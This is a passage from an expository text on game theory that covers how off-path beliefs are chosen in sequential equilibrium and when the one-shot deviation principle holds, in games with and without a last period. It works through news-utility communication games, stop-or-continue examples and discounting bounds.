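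Other definitions fall between weak perfect Bayesian and sequential equilibrium. Bonanno ranks histories by plausibility, and a surprised player believes that one of the most plausible histories still possible has occurred. His definition guarantees subgame perfection, but Watson notes that a 2013 version of it doesn't restrict the receiver's belief in the designer's game.

### Beliefs chosen to fit the equilibrium

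Even the strictest of these conditions usually leaves a range of beliefs, and the analyst picks one that supports the equilibrium. Milchtaich (2026), in *Agnostic Sequential Rationality*, objects that an equilibrium strategy has to be optimal, but an off-path belief needs no comparable justification. Nor is the belief a convention that the players sustain, because the situation it describes never arises in equilibrium.

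Milchtaich proposes an agnostic sequential equilibrium, in which a player's choice after a surprise must be optimal under every consistent belief. The definition replaces trembles with explanations of the surprise that involve no more deviations than necessary, and the player's action must be a best response to each of them. Milchtaich proves that a set of strategies satisfies this definition exactly when it is a sequential equilibrium under all the beliefs that Kreps and Wilson's condition permits.

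The test is demanding. In the version of the running example where the receiver chooses a number as close as possible to the truth, he would respond to an unexpected g with 25/32 if his belief were 25/32, but with 0.5 if it were 0.5. No number is best under every belief, so the equilibrium in which the sender always says b in period 2 fails the test. The coin toss avoids this problem because the receiver never sees an unexpected message.

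Milchtaich's example of a seller shows how much the choice of off-path beliefs can matter. A dollar is in a blue box or a yellow box with equal probability. The seller knows which and offers to tell the buyer for a price. The buyer can pay and open the right box, or refuse and guess. In perfect Bayesian equilibrium the seller's payoff can be anything from 0 to 1/2. It can be 0.2, for example, if the buyer would take any other price as proof that the dollar is in the blue box. A seller who asked for 0.4 would then get nothing, because the buyer would refuse and open the blue box.

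An agnostic buyer can't rely on that inference. If the dollar is in the yellow box, he gets 0 by refusing to pay and opening the blue one, but 0.6 by paying 0.4, so he can't rule out paying. He can rule out paying more than 1/2, because choosing a box by coin toss gives him an expected payoff of 1/2 wherever the dollar is. The seller's only payoff under Milchtaich's approach is 1/2.

This result requires defining a solution as a set of strategies that leaves some of the buyer's responses open. Some games have no single strategy profile that passes the agnostic test. A set-valued solution always exists, but in some games it may exclude very little.

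Milchtaich also accepts that some explanations of a surprise are better than others, even if they involve the same number of deviations. In a game that Cho and Kreps introduced, a bully watches a man order breakfast, who is surly with probability 0.9 and otherwise wimpy. Surly men prefer beer and wimpy men prefer quiche, but both care more about avoiding a fight, and the bully wants to fight only wimpy men. In one sequential equilibrium, both types order quiche because the bully would fight anyone who ordered beer, believing him at least as likely to be wimpy as surly. But a wimpy man could only lose by ordering beer, since he already gets his favourite breakfast and no fight.

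Ruling out such beliefs eliminates this equilibrium and leaves the one in which both types order beer. Before the restriction, neither equilibrium is agnostic, because the bully's response to the unexpected breakfast depends on what he believes. The restriction makes the beer equilibrium agnostic because the equilibrium now has to hold under fewer beliefs. So the same restriction can remove sequential equilibria and add agnostic ones.

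### Leaving part of the construction blank

In a long game, the analyst may not want to specify what happens after every unexpected move. For finite games, Watson (2023), in *Partially Constructed Sequential Equilibrium (Note)*, gives two conditions under which the analyst can leave some information sets unspecified and still know that there is a full sequential equilibrium that matches the choices and beliefs already specified.

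One condition for omitting information sets is that the choices the analyst does specify must be optimal whatever happens at the omitted ones. Take the sender's first message in state G. If she opens with b, the receiver's belief drops to 0 and she loses about 2.12. His belief will later rise to 1, but even if it rose in the two steps that are best for her, she would regain only 2√0.5, or about 1.41. Opening with g gives her almost 1, so she prefers g in state G however the analyst fills in the periods after b. In state B she is indifferent between the two messages only if the belief stays at 0 after b, so the analyst can't omit the periods after b in that state.

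The other condition prevents the omitted choices from changing the specified beliefs. In one of Watson's examples, player 1 should choose c but may tremble, choosing a with probability 1/k and b with probability 1/k², where k grows without limit. Player 3 should therefore conclude that any deviation was a. However, player 3 moves after a only if player 2, whose choice the analyst has omitted, makes a particular kind of move. If player 2 makes that move with probability 1/k², play reaches player 3 through a with probability of about 1/k³ and through b with probability of about 1/k², so player 3 will conclude that player 1 chose b.

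Watson solves this by making the trembles at omitted information sets shrink more slowly. If player 2 makes every move with probability at least 1/√k, the route through a has probability at least 1/k^1.5. As k grows, this becomes much larger than 1/k², so player 3 believes that player 1 chose a. The method would not work if the analyst wanted player 3 to think a exactly twice as likely as b, because that ratio depends on player 2's actual probabilities.

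In general terms, Watson's condition requires that all the specified actions a player thinks possible be compatible with the same omitted actions. His last example violates this condition. Player 2's belief that two of player 1's actions are equally likely is correct only if player 3, whose move the analyst omitted, also mixes evenly between two actions. The partial construction has player 1 choose c and passes every test at the specified information sets, but player 1 chooses a or b in every full sequential equilibrium.

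## The one-shot deviation principle when the game has a last period

After writing down a strategy and a belief map, an analyst still has to check that the sender would follow the strategy. The sender might deviate more than once, for example by giving false hope twice and then admitting the truth, or by accepting a loss in one period to gain more in the next. The one-shot deviation principle lets the analyst ignore all such combinations. If the game has a last period, and the sender can never gain by changing one choice and then returning to her strategy, she cannot gain by changing several choices either.

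In *More on The One-Shot Deviation Principle*, Ray traces the idea to David Blackwell's 1965 work on dynamic programming, the mathematics of making decisions in stages. Blackwell's problem had a single decision-maker, and Ray explains that the principle applies to games because each player faces a problem of this kind once we fix what the others do.

### The sender's decision problem

In a communication game, we fix the receiver's behavior by holding the belief map constant. The receiver sees the sender's messages but not her strategy, so a deviation can change which history occurs but not what he concludes from that history. The state and the full sequence of messages then determine the sender's payoff.

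Take one of the states and a history h after which the sender has to speak. Let V(h) be the payoff she can expect from that point on if she follows her strategy. Let V(h, m) be her payoff if she sends message m now and follows her strategy afterwards. In Duraj and He's game,

V(h, m) = μ(π(hm) − π(h)) + V(hm),

where π(h) is the receiver's belief after h, and hm is the history h followed by m. When no messages remain, V(h) is the news utility from learning the truth, which is μ(1 − π(h)) in G and μ(−π(h)) in B. The news utility in each period depends on the belief in the period before, but this causes no difficulty because the history already determines that belief.

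The strategy passes the one-step check at this state-history pair if V(h, m) is at most V(h) for every message m. Since V(h) is an average over the messages that the strategy uses, each of those messages must then give exactly V(h). The analyst doesn't have to check random deviations separately, because their payoffs are averages of the payoffs from single messages.

A sender who deviates once and follows the strategy afterwards may still change all of their later messages, because the strategy can prescribe different messages after the new history.

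Graf, Engesser and Nebel (2024), in *Symbolic Computation of Sequential Equilibria*, write these checks as algebra. For every action, the gain from switching to it must be at most zero, and the gain multiplied by the action's probability must equal zero. They add equations for Kreps and Wilson's consistency condition to get a system whose solutions are exactly the sequential equilibria of a finite game. Their program solves the system symbolically.

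A strategy is optimal at a state-history pair if no plan for the rest of the game gives the sender more than V(h). The one-shot deviation principle is that a strategy in a game with a last period is optimal at every pair if and only if it passes the one-step check at every pair.

### Undoing the last departure

Half of the proof is immediate because a one-shot deviation is itself a plan for the rest of the game. If no plan does better than a given strategy, then no one-shot deviation does either.

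For the other half, suppose that the strategy passes every check, but that after some history h, in one of the states, another plan gives the sender more. Because the game has a last period, there is a last period in which this plan departs from the strategy. Let h′ be a history in that period where it departs. From h′ on, the plan differs from the strategy only in the choice at h′. This is a one-shot deviation, so by the check at h′, it gives the sender no more than V(h′).

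Suppose we now change the plan at h′ back to what the strategy prescribes. The sender's payoff from h′ on does not fall. Her payoff before h′ and the probability that she reaches h′ stay the same, so her payoff from h on does not fall either.

We can do the same at every other history in that period where the plan departs from the strategy. The revised plan is at least as good as the original, and its last departure now comes in an earlier period. We repeat the procedure until no departures remain. The plan has then turned into the strategy without ever becoming worse, so it cannot have been better than the strategy to begin with. (Without a last period there may be no last departure to undo, and the proof needs a further assumption.)

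The same procedure can find a profitable one-shot deviation from a strategy that is not optimal. For example, when λ = 1.5, the plan of sending g in every period in state B last departs from the committed sender's path when the belief is 0.715, where the path has the sender send g only about half the time. Undoing that departure lowers the sender's payoff from that point on from about −1.02 to −1.15, so sending g there is a profitable one-shot deviation from the path.

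Battigalli (2026), in *Rational Planning in Multistage Games*, proves the principle by folding back, which means finding the best achievable payoff at the last decisions first, then working back to the start. At a last decision there is no later action to change, so a strategy passes the one-step check exactly when it is optimal. Suppose this also holds at every decision with at most k periods left. With k + 1 periods left, the check compares actions that are each followed by the best possible continuation, so a strategy that passes it is optimal there too.

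In one of Battigalli's examples, a player can take a payoff of 2 or enter a game with another player. He expects one action in that game to give him 1.5 and the other 0.5. He would choose the first, so entering is worth 1.5 to him and he takes the 2. His strategy still has to specify the first action, although he never uses it.

Neither proof requires a finite set of messages. As Battigalli notes, a player with infinitely many options may have no best one, but versions of the result still hold if the game has a last period.

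### How much work this saves

A strategy with two messages and ten speaking periods has 2,046 probabilities, one for each of 1,023 histories in each of two states. Each state-history pair requires one comparison between g and b. A plan for one state picks a message after each of the 1,023 histories, so there are 2^1,023 such plans, a number with 308 digits.

Many of these plans differ only at histories that cannot occur if the sender follows them. If the history contains only the sender's own messages, every plan leads to one of just 1,024 message sequences, and a computer could easily compare them all. The one-shot deviation principle reduces the work much more when the history includes other events. Suppose a public coin toss follows each message. The sender can then make each message depend on all the earlier tosses, and there are 2^1,023 ways to do this, each of which can lead to different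 behaviour. The number of histories rises to 349,525 per state, which a computer can still check one at a time.

The individual checks are also easy if the analyst works backward from the last speaking period, because when she reaches h she already knows V(hm) for each message m.

### The six checks in the running example

In the running example, the sender speaks after three histories and there are two states, so we need six checks. Each payoff in the table counts news utility from that point on.

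| State | Messages so far | Payoff from g | Payoff from b | Strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | g | 0.468 | 0.468 | coin toss |
| B | g | −2.652 | −2.652 | coin toss |
| G | b | 1 | 1 | coin toss |
| B | b | 0 | 0 | coin toss |
| G | none | 0.998 | −1.121 | g |
| B | none | −2.121 | −2.121 | g with probability 0.28 |

At the first four pairs the sender is babbling, so she gets the same payoff whatever she says, and the coin toss passes.

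The two opening checks add the news utility from the first message to one of those four values. In state G, for example, g gives 0.530 now and 0.468 later, and the strategy's choice of g passes the check.

In state B the last check passes too, because the belief of 25/32 makes the sender indifferent between the two messages.

These six comparisons show, by the one-shot deviation principle, that no plan does better after any history in either state. Because the sender knows the state, the prior affects the comparisons only through the receiver's beliefs.

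### Why the unreached histories count

In general, it isn't enough to check only the pairs that occur when the sender follows her strategy. In the running example, checking only those pairs would save one check, the one in state G after b.

In a variant of the running example with the same payoffs, the sender says b in both periods whatever the state. The receiver learns nothing from b, so his belief stays at 1/2. It also stays at 1/2 if she says g in only one period, but the belief map raises it to 25/32 if she says g twice. Bayes' rule allows this because the history (g, g) is off-path, and even a receiver who has already heard an unexpected g expects b next.

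This strategy passes the one-shot deviation test at every reached pair. If the sender opens with g and then returns to the strategy, the belief stays at 1/2, just as it does if she opens with b. After an opening b, the second message has no effect. But a sender in state G can raise her payoff from 0.707 to 0.998 by saying g twice.

Neither departure benefits the sender without the other. The complete set of checks still detects the plan, because it includes state G after history g. There, g gives 0.998 and b gives 0.707, so the strategy's choice of b fails. The same reasoning applies to a sender who accepts a loss now for a larger gain later. If a second departure more than makes up for the first, it is profitable by itself at the history where she makes it, even if her strategy never leads there.

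A test for Nash equilibrium would also have ruled out the plan of saying g twice, because it compares whole plans from the start of the game. A Nash equilibrium passes every one-step check at the reached pairs, since each of those deviations is also a whole plan. The example shows that passing these checks does not guarantee a Nash equilibrium.

But a strategy can pass the Nash test despite bad choices at unreached histories, such as the rejection of one apple each in the earlier example. A different belief map for the strategy of always saying b creates the same problem in a communication game. Suppose that an opening g lowers the belief to 0.1, a following b leaves it there, and a second g raises it to 0.5. Every plan that opens with g then gives the sender less than her strategy does. The best such plan gives −0.56 in state G, compared with 0.71 from the strategy, and −2.85 in state B,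 compared with −2.12. The sender therefore has no reason to abandon her strategy at the start, so it passes the Nash test.

The strategy does fail the one-step check in state G after an opening g. It prescribes b, which gives √0.9 ≈ 0.95, while a second g gives √0.4 + √0.5 ≈ 1.34, so the sender would not follow it if she got there.

The analyst can repair this construction by having the sender reveal the state after an opening g. The sender then says g in state G and b in state B, and the beliefs after these messages are 1 and 0. All the checks now pass, and the sender still opens with b. In the two-apples example, however, a repair changes the outcome, because the proposer would then keep at least one apple.

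### Preferences that change over time

In the proof, the check at h′ shows that undoing a departure doesn't hurt the sender from h′ on. To conclude that it doesn't hurt her as judged at the earlier history h, we have to assume that she ranks the possible continuations the same way at both dates.

Ray explicitly assumes that if one path through the game is at least as good as another from an earlier point, it is also at least as good from the point where the two separate. Finite games with payoffs only at the end satisfy this assumption automatically. Total news utility also satisfies it, because two paths share all their payoffs up to the point where they separate.

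Present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to current payoffs, violates the assumption. Suppose an executive gives full weight to her payoff in the current period and half weight to every later payoff. In period 1 she can prepare a candid report on a failed project, which lowers her payoff in that period by 0.5. If she has prepared it, she can publish it in period 2. Publishing lowers her period-2 payoff by 3 through embarrassment and raises her period-3 payoff by 5 through renewed trust. If she doesn't publish, she gets nothing more.

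Suppose her strategy is not to prepare the report, and not to publish it if she has prepared it. In period 2, publishing is worth −3 + 5/2 = −0.5 to her, so she does not gain by deviating then. In period 1, preparing a report that she will not publish is worth −0.5, so she does not gain by deviating only in that period either. But viewed from period 1, preparing the report and publishing it is worth −0.5 + (−3 + 5)/2 = 0.5, which is more than the 0 she gets from her strategy.

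Undoing the decision to publish raises her payoff by 0.5 under her period-2 weights but lowers it by 1 under her period-1 weights. To use the proof here, we would have to infer from the gain under the period-2 weights that there is no loss under the period-1 weights. Without present bias, publishing would be worth 2 in period 2, and we would find that the strategy was wrong by checking that period.

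It is debatable whether the executive is making a mistake. Battigalli treats passing the one-step checks as the basic meaning of rational planning, because a player who can predict her own behaviour has no use for a plan that she will abandon. The executive knows that she won't publish, so she doesn't prepare. Battigalli describes this as a kind of equilibrium within one person. Passing the checks guarantees that no other plan would be better only if her preferences are consistent over time.

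### Beliefs that do not fit together

A player who doesn't know the state evaluates each choice using his current beliefs, so the proof also requires his beliefs at successive decisions to be consistent with one another.

Suppose a receiver thinks states G and B are equally likely. He can stop, which gives him 0, or continue. If he continues, he learns nothing about the state and can then decline, which gives him −0.1, or accept, which gives him 3 in G and −1 in B. His strategy is to stop, and to decline if he reaches the second decision. Because he stops, the second decision is off-path, and the analyst assigns him the belief that the state is certainly B if he reaches it.

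He cannot gain by deviating at only one decision. At the second decision, he expects −1 from accepting, so he prefers to decline. At the first, continuing and then declining would give him −0.1, so he prefers to stop. But at the start, his expected payoff from continuing and then accepting is (3 − 1)/2 = 1.

The proof fails when we undo the decision to accept. Declining instead raises his payoff from −1 to −0.1 under the belief he holds at the second decision, but lowers it from 1 to −0.1 under the belief he holds at the first. His preferences are the same at both decisions, but his belief has changed even though he has learned nothing.

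Weak perfect Bayesian equilibrium, called weak sequential equilibrium in Bonanno's *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015), permits this second belief.

Hendon, Jacobsen and Sloth (1996), in *The One-Shot-Deviation Principle for Sequential Rationality*, extended the principle to games with private information. They had circulated the result in a 1992 discussion paper and recommended it there for practical work with sequential and perfect Bayesian equilibrium. Their condition on beliefs, pre-consistency, is weaker than the one in Kreps and Wilson's definition of sequential equilibrium, so every sequential equilibrium satisfies it.

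Watson's minimal consistency has the same purpose. If a player at one of his decisions gives positive probability to the other players' strategies and the moves of chance allowing him to reach his next decision, he must update by Bayes' rule when he gets there. This holds even if he got there by departing from his own strategy. In the stop-or-continue example, chance has chosen the state and no other player has moved. The only unexpected move was his own, so his belief must stay at one half. He then expects 1 from accepting, so his plan to decline fails the check at the second decision.

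Watson's proof of the principle also works backwards from the last stage, undoing a deviation one stage at a time. Minimal consistency ensures that the player evaluates a late departure using the belief he would have predicted for that decision from his earlier belief. Without that link, a late departure that is unprofitable under his later belief could still be profitable under his earlier one.

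Perea's *A Note on the One-Deviation Property in Extensive Form Games* (2002) shows that updating consistency, a weaker version of pre-consistency, is both sufficient and necessary for the principle. It is necessary in the sense that, if beliefs violate it, there are payoffs for which no one-step deviation is profitable but a longer deviation is. Watson describes updating consistency as slightly weaker than his own condition, with the same implications for outcomes.

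Even a small mismatch can make the principle fail for some payoffs. Suppose the receiver's belief in G falls only from 0.5 to 0.49 after he continues. Accepting gives him 1.03 in G and −1 in B, and declining gives him −0.001. At the second decision he expects about −0.005 from accepting, so he declines. At the first decision he therefore prefers to stop. But under his initial belief of 0.5, he expects 0.015 from continuing and then accepting.

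Graf and colleagues give another example of this, in a game where one player moves twice. Changing his second action lowers his expected payoff from 2 to 0 under the belief he holds at that point, but raises it from 1 to 2 under his earlier belief.

A game in Battigalli's slides on *Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium* (2026) shows how a mismatch can affect a receiver's response to a message. Player 1 knows which of two states holds, and either ends the game or lets player 2 move. Player 2 can take a payoff of 1, or continue and guess the state, which gives him 3 if he is right and 0 if he is wrong. Continuing and guessing the more likely state always gives him an expected payoff of at least 1.5, so he should never take the 1.

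But suppose he is certain of the second state when player 1 passes the move, and would become certain of the first if he continued. At the later decision he would guess the first state. At the earlier one he expects that guess to be wrong, so he takes the 1, and both checks pass. Battigalli rules this out by requiring a player's belief about others to be independent of his own action, which forces the two beliefs to be equal.

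Applying Bayes' rule off the path as well as on it does not always remove the problem. Merotto and Wolitzky (2026), in *Conditional Probability Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium*, propose a definition that applies the rule in both places but lets players form any common belief after an event of probability zero. It also allows mistakes to be correlated. In the stop-or-continue example, the receiver's mistakes of continuing could become rare faster in G than in B, and his belief after continuing would then approach certainty of B.

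Checking single deviations is therefore not enough under their condition on beliefs. Their definition still excludes the strategy of stopping and declining, because it compares a player's strategy with every alternative plan at each decision. Watson defines rational behaviour by single deviations, so his definition rules the strategy out only if minimal consistency is also imposed.

### Why an informed sender avoids this problem

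A sender who knows the state and sees every public event always knows which state-history pair she is in, even after she deviates. What she knows at each decision is therefore consistent with what she knew at the previous one. Her expectations about the rest of the game depend on her own strategy, the belief map and the probabilities of any public lottery, and a deviation changes none of these.

The analyst can therefore use the one-step checks for the sender whatever the receiver believes off the path. An implausible off-path belief may make an equilibrium unconvincing, and it may help the sender's strategy pass a check it would otherwise fail. But if the sender has a profitable plan for deviating, her strategy will still fail at least one of the checks.

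If the receiver also acts, the analyst has to check his choices separately. In the version of Duraj and He's game where he picks a number in each period, his choice affects neither the sender's later messages nor his own later payoffs, so picking the best number in each period is also his best plan. A receiver who can pay to keep listening faces linked decisions, as in the stop-or-continue example, and his beliefs must be consistent from one decision to the next. The same applies to a sender who learns the state gradually.

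## The one-shot deviation principle when the game has no last period

The proof for finite games takes a plan that deviates from the strategy and undoes its last deviation first. If the game has no last period, the sender can keep deviating forever, so there may be no last deviation to undo.

The principle can fail when the proof has this gap. Suppose a sender says either "hold" or "reveal" in every period. She earns 1 if she says "hold" in every period for ever, and 0 otherwise. Her strategy is to say "reveal" after every history, which gives her 0. If she says "hold" any finite number of times and then returns to her strategy, she still gets 0. The strategy therefore passes every one-step check, even though saying "hold" for ever would give her 1.

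The finite deviations in this example do not lower the player's payoff. *Does Backwards Induction Imply Subgame Perfection?* (Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger, 2015) gives an example in which they do. Two players with identical payoffs take turns to stop or continue. If player 1 stops at move w, both get −1/w, and if player 2 stops at move w, both get 1/w. If nobody ever stops, both get 1. Player 1's strategy is always to continue, and player 2's is always to stop. At move 2, player 2 gets 1/2 by stopping. She gets 1/4 if she waits one turn and 1/6 if she waits two, so each further delay makes her worse off. But if she never stops, she gets 1.

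### Continuity at infinity

In both games, a large part of the payoff stays undecided however long the players have played. Continuity at infinity excludes this. He and Sun (2015), in *Dynamic Games with Almost Perfect Information*, define it by comparing pairs of complete histories that are identical before period T. Let w(T) be the largest difference in any player's payoff between two such histories (or the least upper bound, if there is no largest). The game is continuous at infinity if w(T) goes to zero as T grows. He and Sun call the condition standard and cite a 1983 article by Drew Fudenberg and David Levine.

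In the "hold" game, w(T) is 1 for every T, because a sender who has held until then can still either earn the 1 or lose it. Discounting usually prevents this. Suppose that the payoff in each period lies in a range of width R, and that a payoff t periods ahead has weight δ^t, where δ is below 1. Two histories that agree in periods 0 to T − 1 can then differ in total payoff by at most

R(δ^T + δ^(T+1) + …) = R · δ^T / (1 − δ),

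which goes to zero.

Streufert (2023), in *Dynamic Programming for Pure-Strategy Subgame Perfection in an Arbitrary Game*, adapts the fable of the boy who cried wolf. Each day a wolf decides whether to attack, a kid who sees no wolf decides whether to cry "Wolf!" anyway, and the town decides whether to run to a cry. The discount factor is 0.1, so each day determines roughly one more decimal digit of every player's total payoff. In one equilibrium the wolf stays away, the kid cries wolf every day and the town ignores him. Each player has infinitely many alternative strategies, but Streufert confirms the equilibrium by comparing choices within a single day.

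### Cutting off an endless deviation

Continuity at infinity lets us repair the proof in two steps. Suppose the sender has a strategy from which no one-shot deviation is profitable, but after some history, in one of the states, another plan gives the sender 2ε more.

We first shorten the plan by choosing a date N late enough that w(N) is at most ε and having the sender return to her strategy from N on. She still follows the original plan before N, so whatever has happened by N, the change lowers her payoff by at most ε. The shortened plan still gives her at least ε more than the strategy.

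The second step is to apply the finite argument. The shortened plan departs from the strategy in only finitely many periods, so it can't give the sender more than the strategy does. This contradicts the gain of ε.

The proof in Ray's note has the same two steps. Like the finite proof, it assumes that preferences are consistent over time. It also assumes continuity at each path, meaning that for any ε, all paths that share enough of its first steps have payoffs within ε of its own. Ray takes a path that beats the strategy by 2ε, follows it for N steps, and then returns to the strategy. Undoing all but the first of these steps leaves a single deviation that is still profitable, which contradicts the assumption that the strategy has no profitable one-shot deviation.

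Ray's condition lets the number of steps depend on the path, while He and Sun's requires one date that works for all paths. If each period has only finitely many possible messages and public events, the two conditions are equivalent. Discounted sums of bounded payoffs satisfy both. According to Ray, Blackwell's 1965 article dealt with payoffs of this kind.

### Half of continuity is enough

When we cut a plan off, its payoff must not fall by much, but it may rise. Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger show that the principle therefore needs only lower semi-continuity. Roughly, any history that agrees with a given history for long enough can't be much worse than it. They credit Blair with a similar result from 1984 for a single decision-maker.

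Reversing the payoffs of the "hold" game shows the difference. Suppose the sender gets 0 if she holds forever and 1 if she ever reveals. Her payoff still depends on what she does after any given date, so the game is not continuous at infinity. But the principle works. Always holding gives her 0, and the first check shows that revealing would give her 1.

Streufert uses a closely related condition, lower-convergence, which requires the possible falls in a player's payoff to vanish as play continues. He proves a version of the principle for pure strategies in games with any horizon. If some players can't observe everything, the unit he checks may be larger than one decision, as with the single day in the wolf game.

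Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger also show that no continuity condition is necessary if every player has a last decision, even if the game goes on for ever. Suppose, for example, that a new executive speaks in each period of the "hold" game, and that they all earn 1 if everybody holds for ever and 0 otherwise. "Always reveal" is now an equilibrium, because no executive can hold for ever on her own.

### When the truth can come out at any time

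Duraj and He study a version of their news-utility game with no fixed end. The sender speaks in period 1. At the start of each later period, with probability 1 − δ, the receiver learns the state and the game ends; otherwise the sender speaks again. Their example is a central bank chair who has decided next year's policy and wants to announce it gradually, while an employee who also knows the decision may leak it to the press at any time.

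The players do not discount the future, but the sender's later messages matter only if the truth has not come out by then, so the probability δ acts as a discount factor. News utility is also bounded, because μ is continuous and applies to belief changes between −1 and 1. Its values lie in a range of width K = μ(1) − μ(−1), which is 4 for the square-root function with λ = 3.

Consider two plans that agree on the first n messages. They can give the sender different payoffs only if she gets to send message n + 1, which happens with probability δ^n. From then on, the receiver experiences news utility from that message and, on average, in 1/(1 − δ) further periods, counting the one in which he learns the truth. The expected payoffs of the two plans therefore differ by at most

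K · [1 + 1/(1 − δ)] · δ^n.

With δ = 0.9 and K = 4, the bound is 44 × 0.9^n. It is about 15 after ten messages, 0.23 after fifty and 0.0012 after a hundred. The table gives the number of messages needed to bring it below 0.01.

| δ | Average number of messages | Bound after n messages | Messages needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 12 × 0.5^n | 11 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 44 × 0.9^n | 80 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 404 × 0.99^n | 1,056 |

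For example, if δ is 0.9 and a plan beats the strategy by 0.02, the plan cut off after 80 messages still beats the strategy by at least 0.01. The bound is very loose, because a belief can't rise by 1 in every period, but the proof only requires the bound to go to zero. An analyst who uses the principle never has to work out the cut-off date.

However, no single date works for every δ below 1. A bound in Lukyanov's *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (2026) depends on patience in a similar way. In that model, a firm takes each missed audit as evidence that the inspector lacks the capacity to audit. Under certain conditions, the firm breaks the rules after enough missed audits in a row. For every δ below 1, some finite number is enough, but the number given in the proof can become very large when the players are patient.

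### Does the two-message proof need a last period?

Duraj and He remark that their proof that two messages are enough does not rely on T being finite, because, they say, the one-shot deviation property holds in both finite- and infinite-horizon models. The property fails in some infinite-horizon models, such as the "hold" game, but it holds in theirs because μ is bounded and they exclude δ = 1.

Another step in the proof uses the finite horizon. Duraj and He pick a sequence of messages, each of which the sender uses with positive probability when she reaches it. They argue that the sequence has positive probability, so it must give her exactly her equilibrium payoff. But an endless sequence can have probability zero even if each message in it is likely, as happens when the sender chooses her message in every period by tossing a coin.

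The tail bound also fills the gap in this step. If the sender follows the sequence for n messages and then returns to her strategy, she gets her equilibrium payoff, because she was indifferent at each step. In the example, following the sequence forever instead changes that payoff by at most 44 × 0.9^n. This holds for every n, and the bound goes to zero as n grows, so the payoff doesn't change at all. The remark therefore holds for the random-horizon game, and Duraj and He can consider only two messages when they ask which stepwise equilibria survive there.

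### If the truth may never come out

At δ = 1, the sender can talk forever without the receiver learning the truth from anyone else, so the sum of news utilities may be infinite. Suppose the receiver's belief starts at 1/2 and rises by 1/(4k²) after message k, so the first three rises are 1/4, 1/16 and 1/36. All the rises add up to about 0.41, but with the square-root function, message k gives a news utility of 1/(2k), and these utilities sum to infinity. At δ = 0.9, the same messages have a total expected value of about 1.28.

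The one-shot deviation principle can fail at δ = 1 even if payoffs are finite. In a variant of the running example with λ = 3 and a prior of 1/2, the sender's strategy is to say b in every period, whatever the state. If she opens with b, the receiver's belief stays at 1/2 whatever she says later. If she opens with g, it rises to 25/32 and stays there as long as she keeps saying g, but her first b sends it to 0 for good. (Weak perfect Bayesian equilibrium allows this belief map. A receiver who resumed updating after the unexpected g would not lower his belief after b, because the strategy has the sender say b in both states.)

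The strategy gives the sender a payoff of 0. If she opens with g and then returns to the strategy, she gets 0.53 − 2.65 = −2.12. Once she has opened with g, returning lowers her payoff by 2.65 whether she does it now or a period later, so saying g once more gains her nothing. The strategy therefore passes every one-shot deviation check. But if she says g forever, the disappointment that would lower her payoff by 2.65 never occurs, and she keeps the 0.53, which is more than the strategy gives her.

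Now let δ be below 1, and suppose that the state is G and the sender has opened with g. If she says b, she gets −2.65 now and 1 when the truth comes out, or −1.65 in total. If she says g once more and plans to say b after that, the truth comes out before she says b with probability 1 − δ, in which case she gets 0.47 instead of −1.65. The extra g raises her expected payoff by 2.12 × (1 − δ), which is 0.212 when δ is 0.9 and 0.021 when δ is 0.99. This gain is positive for every δ below 1, so the strategy always fails this check.

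The gain from saying g until the truth comes out is 2.12 however close δ is to 1. As δ rises, this gain is spread over more periods, so each one-step check detects a smaller part of it, and at δ = 1 no check detects any of it.

### Payoffs that grow

Discounting may not be enough if per-period payoffs are unbounded. Suppose an executive is hiding a loss that would cost her 1 to reveal today. This cost grows by 12 percent each period, and her discount factor is 0.9. Her strategy is to reveal the loss whenever she has not yet done so.

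Waiting one period would raise the cost, measured in today's terms, to 0.9 × 1.12 = 1.008, and waiting ten periods would raise it to about 1.08. Her strategy passes every check against a finite delay, since any such delay makes her worse off. But she would be better off hiding the loss for ever, because she would then avoid the cost entirely.

If the cost grew by 10 percent each period, waiting one period would reduce it to 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99 in today's terms, so she would gain by waiting and the strategy would fail the first check. If it grew by exactly one ninth, it would always be 1 in today's terms. One of Streufert's examples has this structure. A player gets −1 if he leaves the game at any time and 0 if he stays in forever. Always leaving passes every check because he expects to leave next time anyway, so staying in once still gives him −1, even though staying in forever would be better.

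*New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games* (2026) bounds the same product in its condition on growing stakes. From some date on, δ times the ratio of next period's stakes to this period's must stay below a fixed number less than 1. With further conditions on payoffs, one can then solve all sufficiently distant periods at once and work back through the finitely many earlier ones. If the ratio approaches 1, as it does when stakes rise by the same amount every period, the condition holds for every δ below 1.

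Harrison (1972), in *Discrete Dynamic Programming with Unbounded Rewards*, bounds the expected change in the reward from one period to the next instead of the reward itself. If the expected reward starts at c and changes by at most M per period, its size after t periods is at most c + Mt. The weight δ^t shrinks much faster than c + Mt grows, so the distant future again has a negligible effect. Harrison proves that a decision-maker can then get as close as she likes to the best possible payoff with a stationary policy, which depends only on the current state. If she has finitely many actions, some stationary policy is optimal.

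### No discounting at all

Abramsky and Winschel (2018), in *Coalgebraic Analysis of Subgame-perfect Equilibria in Infinite Games without Discounting*, prove a one-deviation principle without assuming that payoffs are continuous. They apply their methods to the dollar auction, in which two bidders take turns either raising their bids by a cent or giving up, and the loser also pays. In every equilibrium they find, one bidder always gives up and the other always continues.

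The theorem is consistent with the "hold" example because it uses a different definition of equilibrium. That definition considers only strategies that would end the game from every point. At each point, it compares the prescribed choice with the other available choice, assuming that the players follow their strategies afterwards, so it never considers an endless deviation. If the "hold" game ended as soon as the sender said "reveal", always revealing would be an equilibrium by this definition, even though holding for ever would give the sender a higher payoff. This matters less in the dollar auction, because two bidders who never gave up would face ever larger bills.

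Without discounting, a sender may also have no best strategy, so the checks cannot confirm one. *Incentive compatibility in sender-receiver stopping games* (Aradhye, Flesch and colleagues, 2020) studies an expert who advises an investor on when to make an irreversible decision. In each period the expert sees a new number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and recommends stopping or continuing. Both players prefer to stop at a higher number, and both get 0 if they never stop. Aradhye and colleagues use the one-shot deviation principle when the game has a last period or the players discount.

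Suppose that the investor follows the advice and the expert's payoff is the number at which the investor stops. With a discount factor of 0.9, the expert should recommend stopping at any number above about 0.63. At that threshold, she is indifferent between stopping and waiting.

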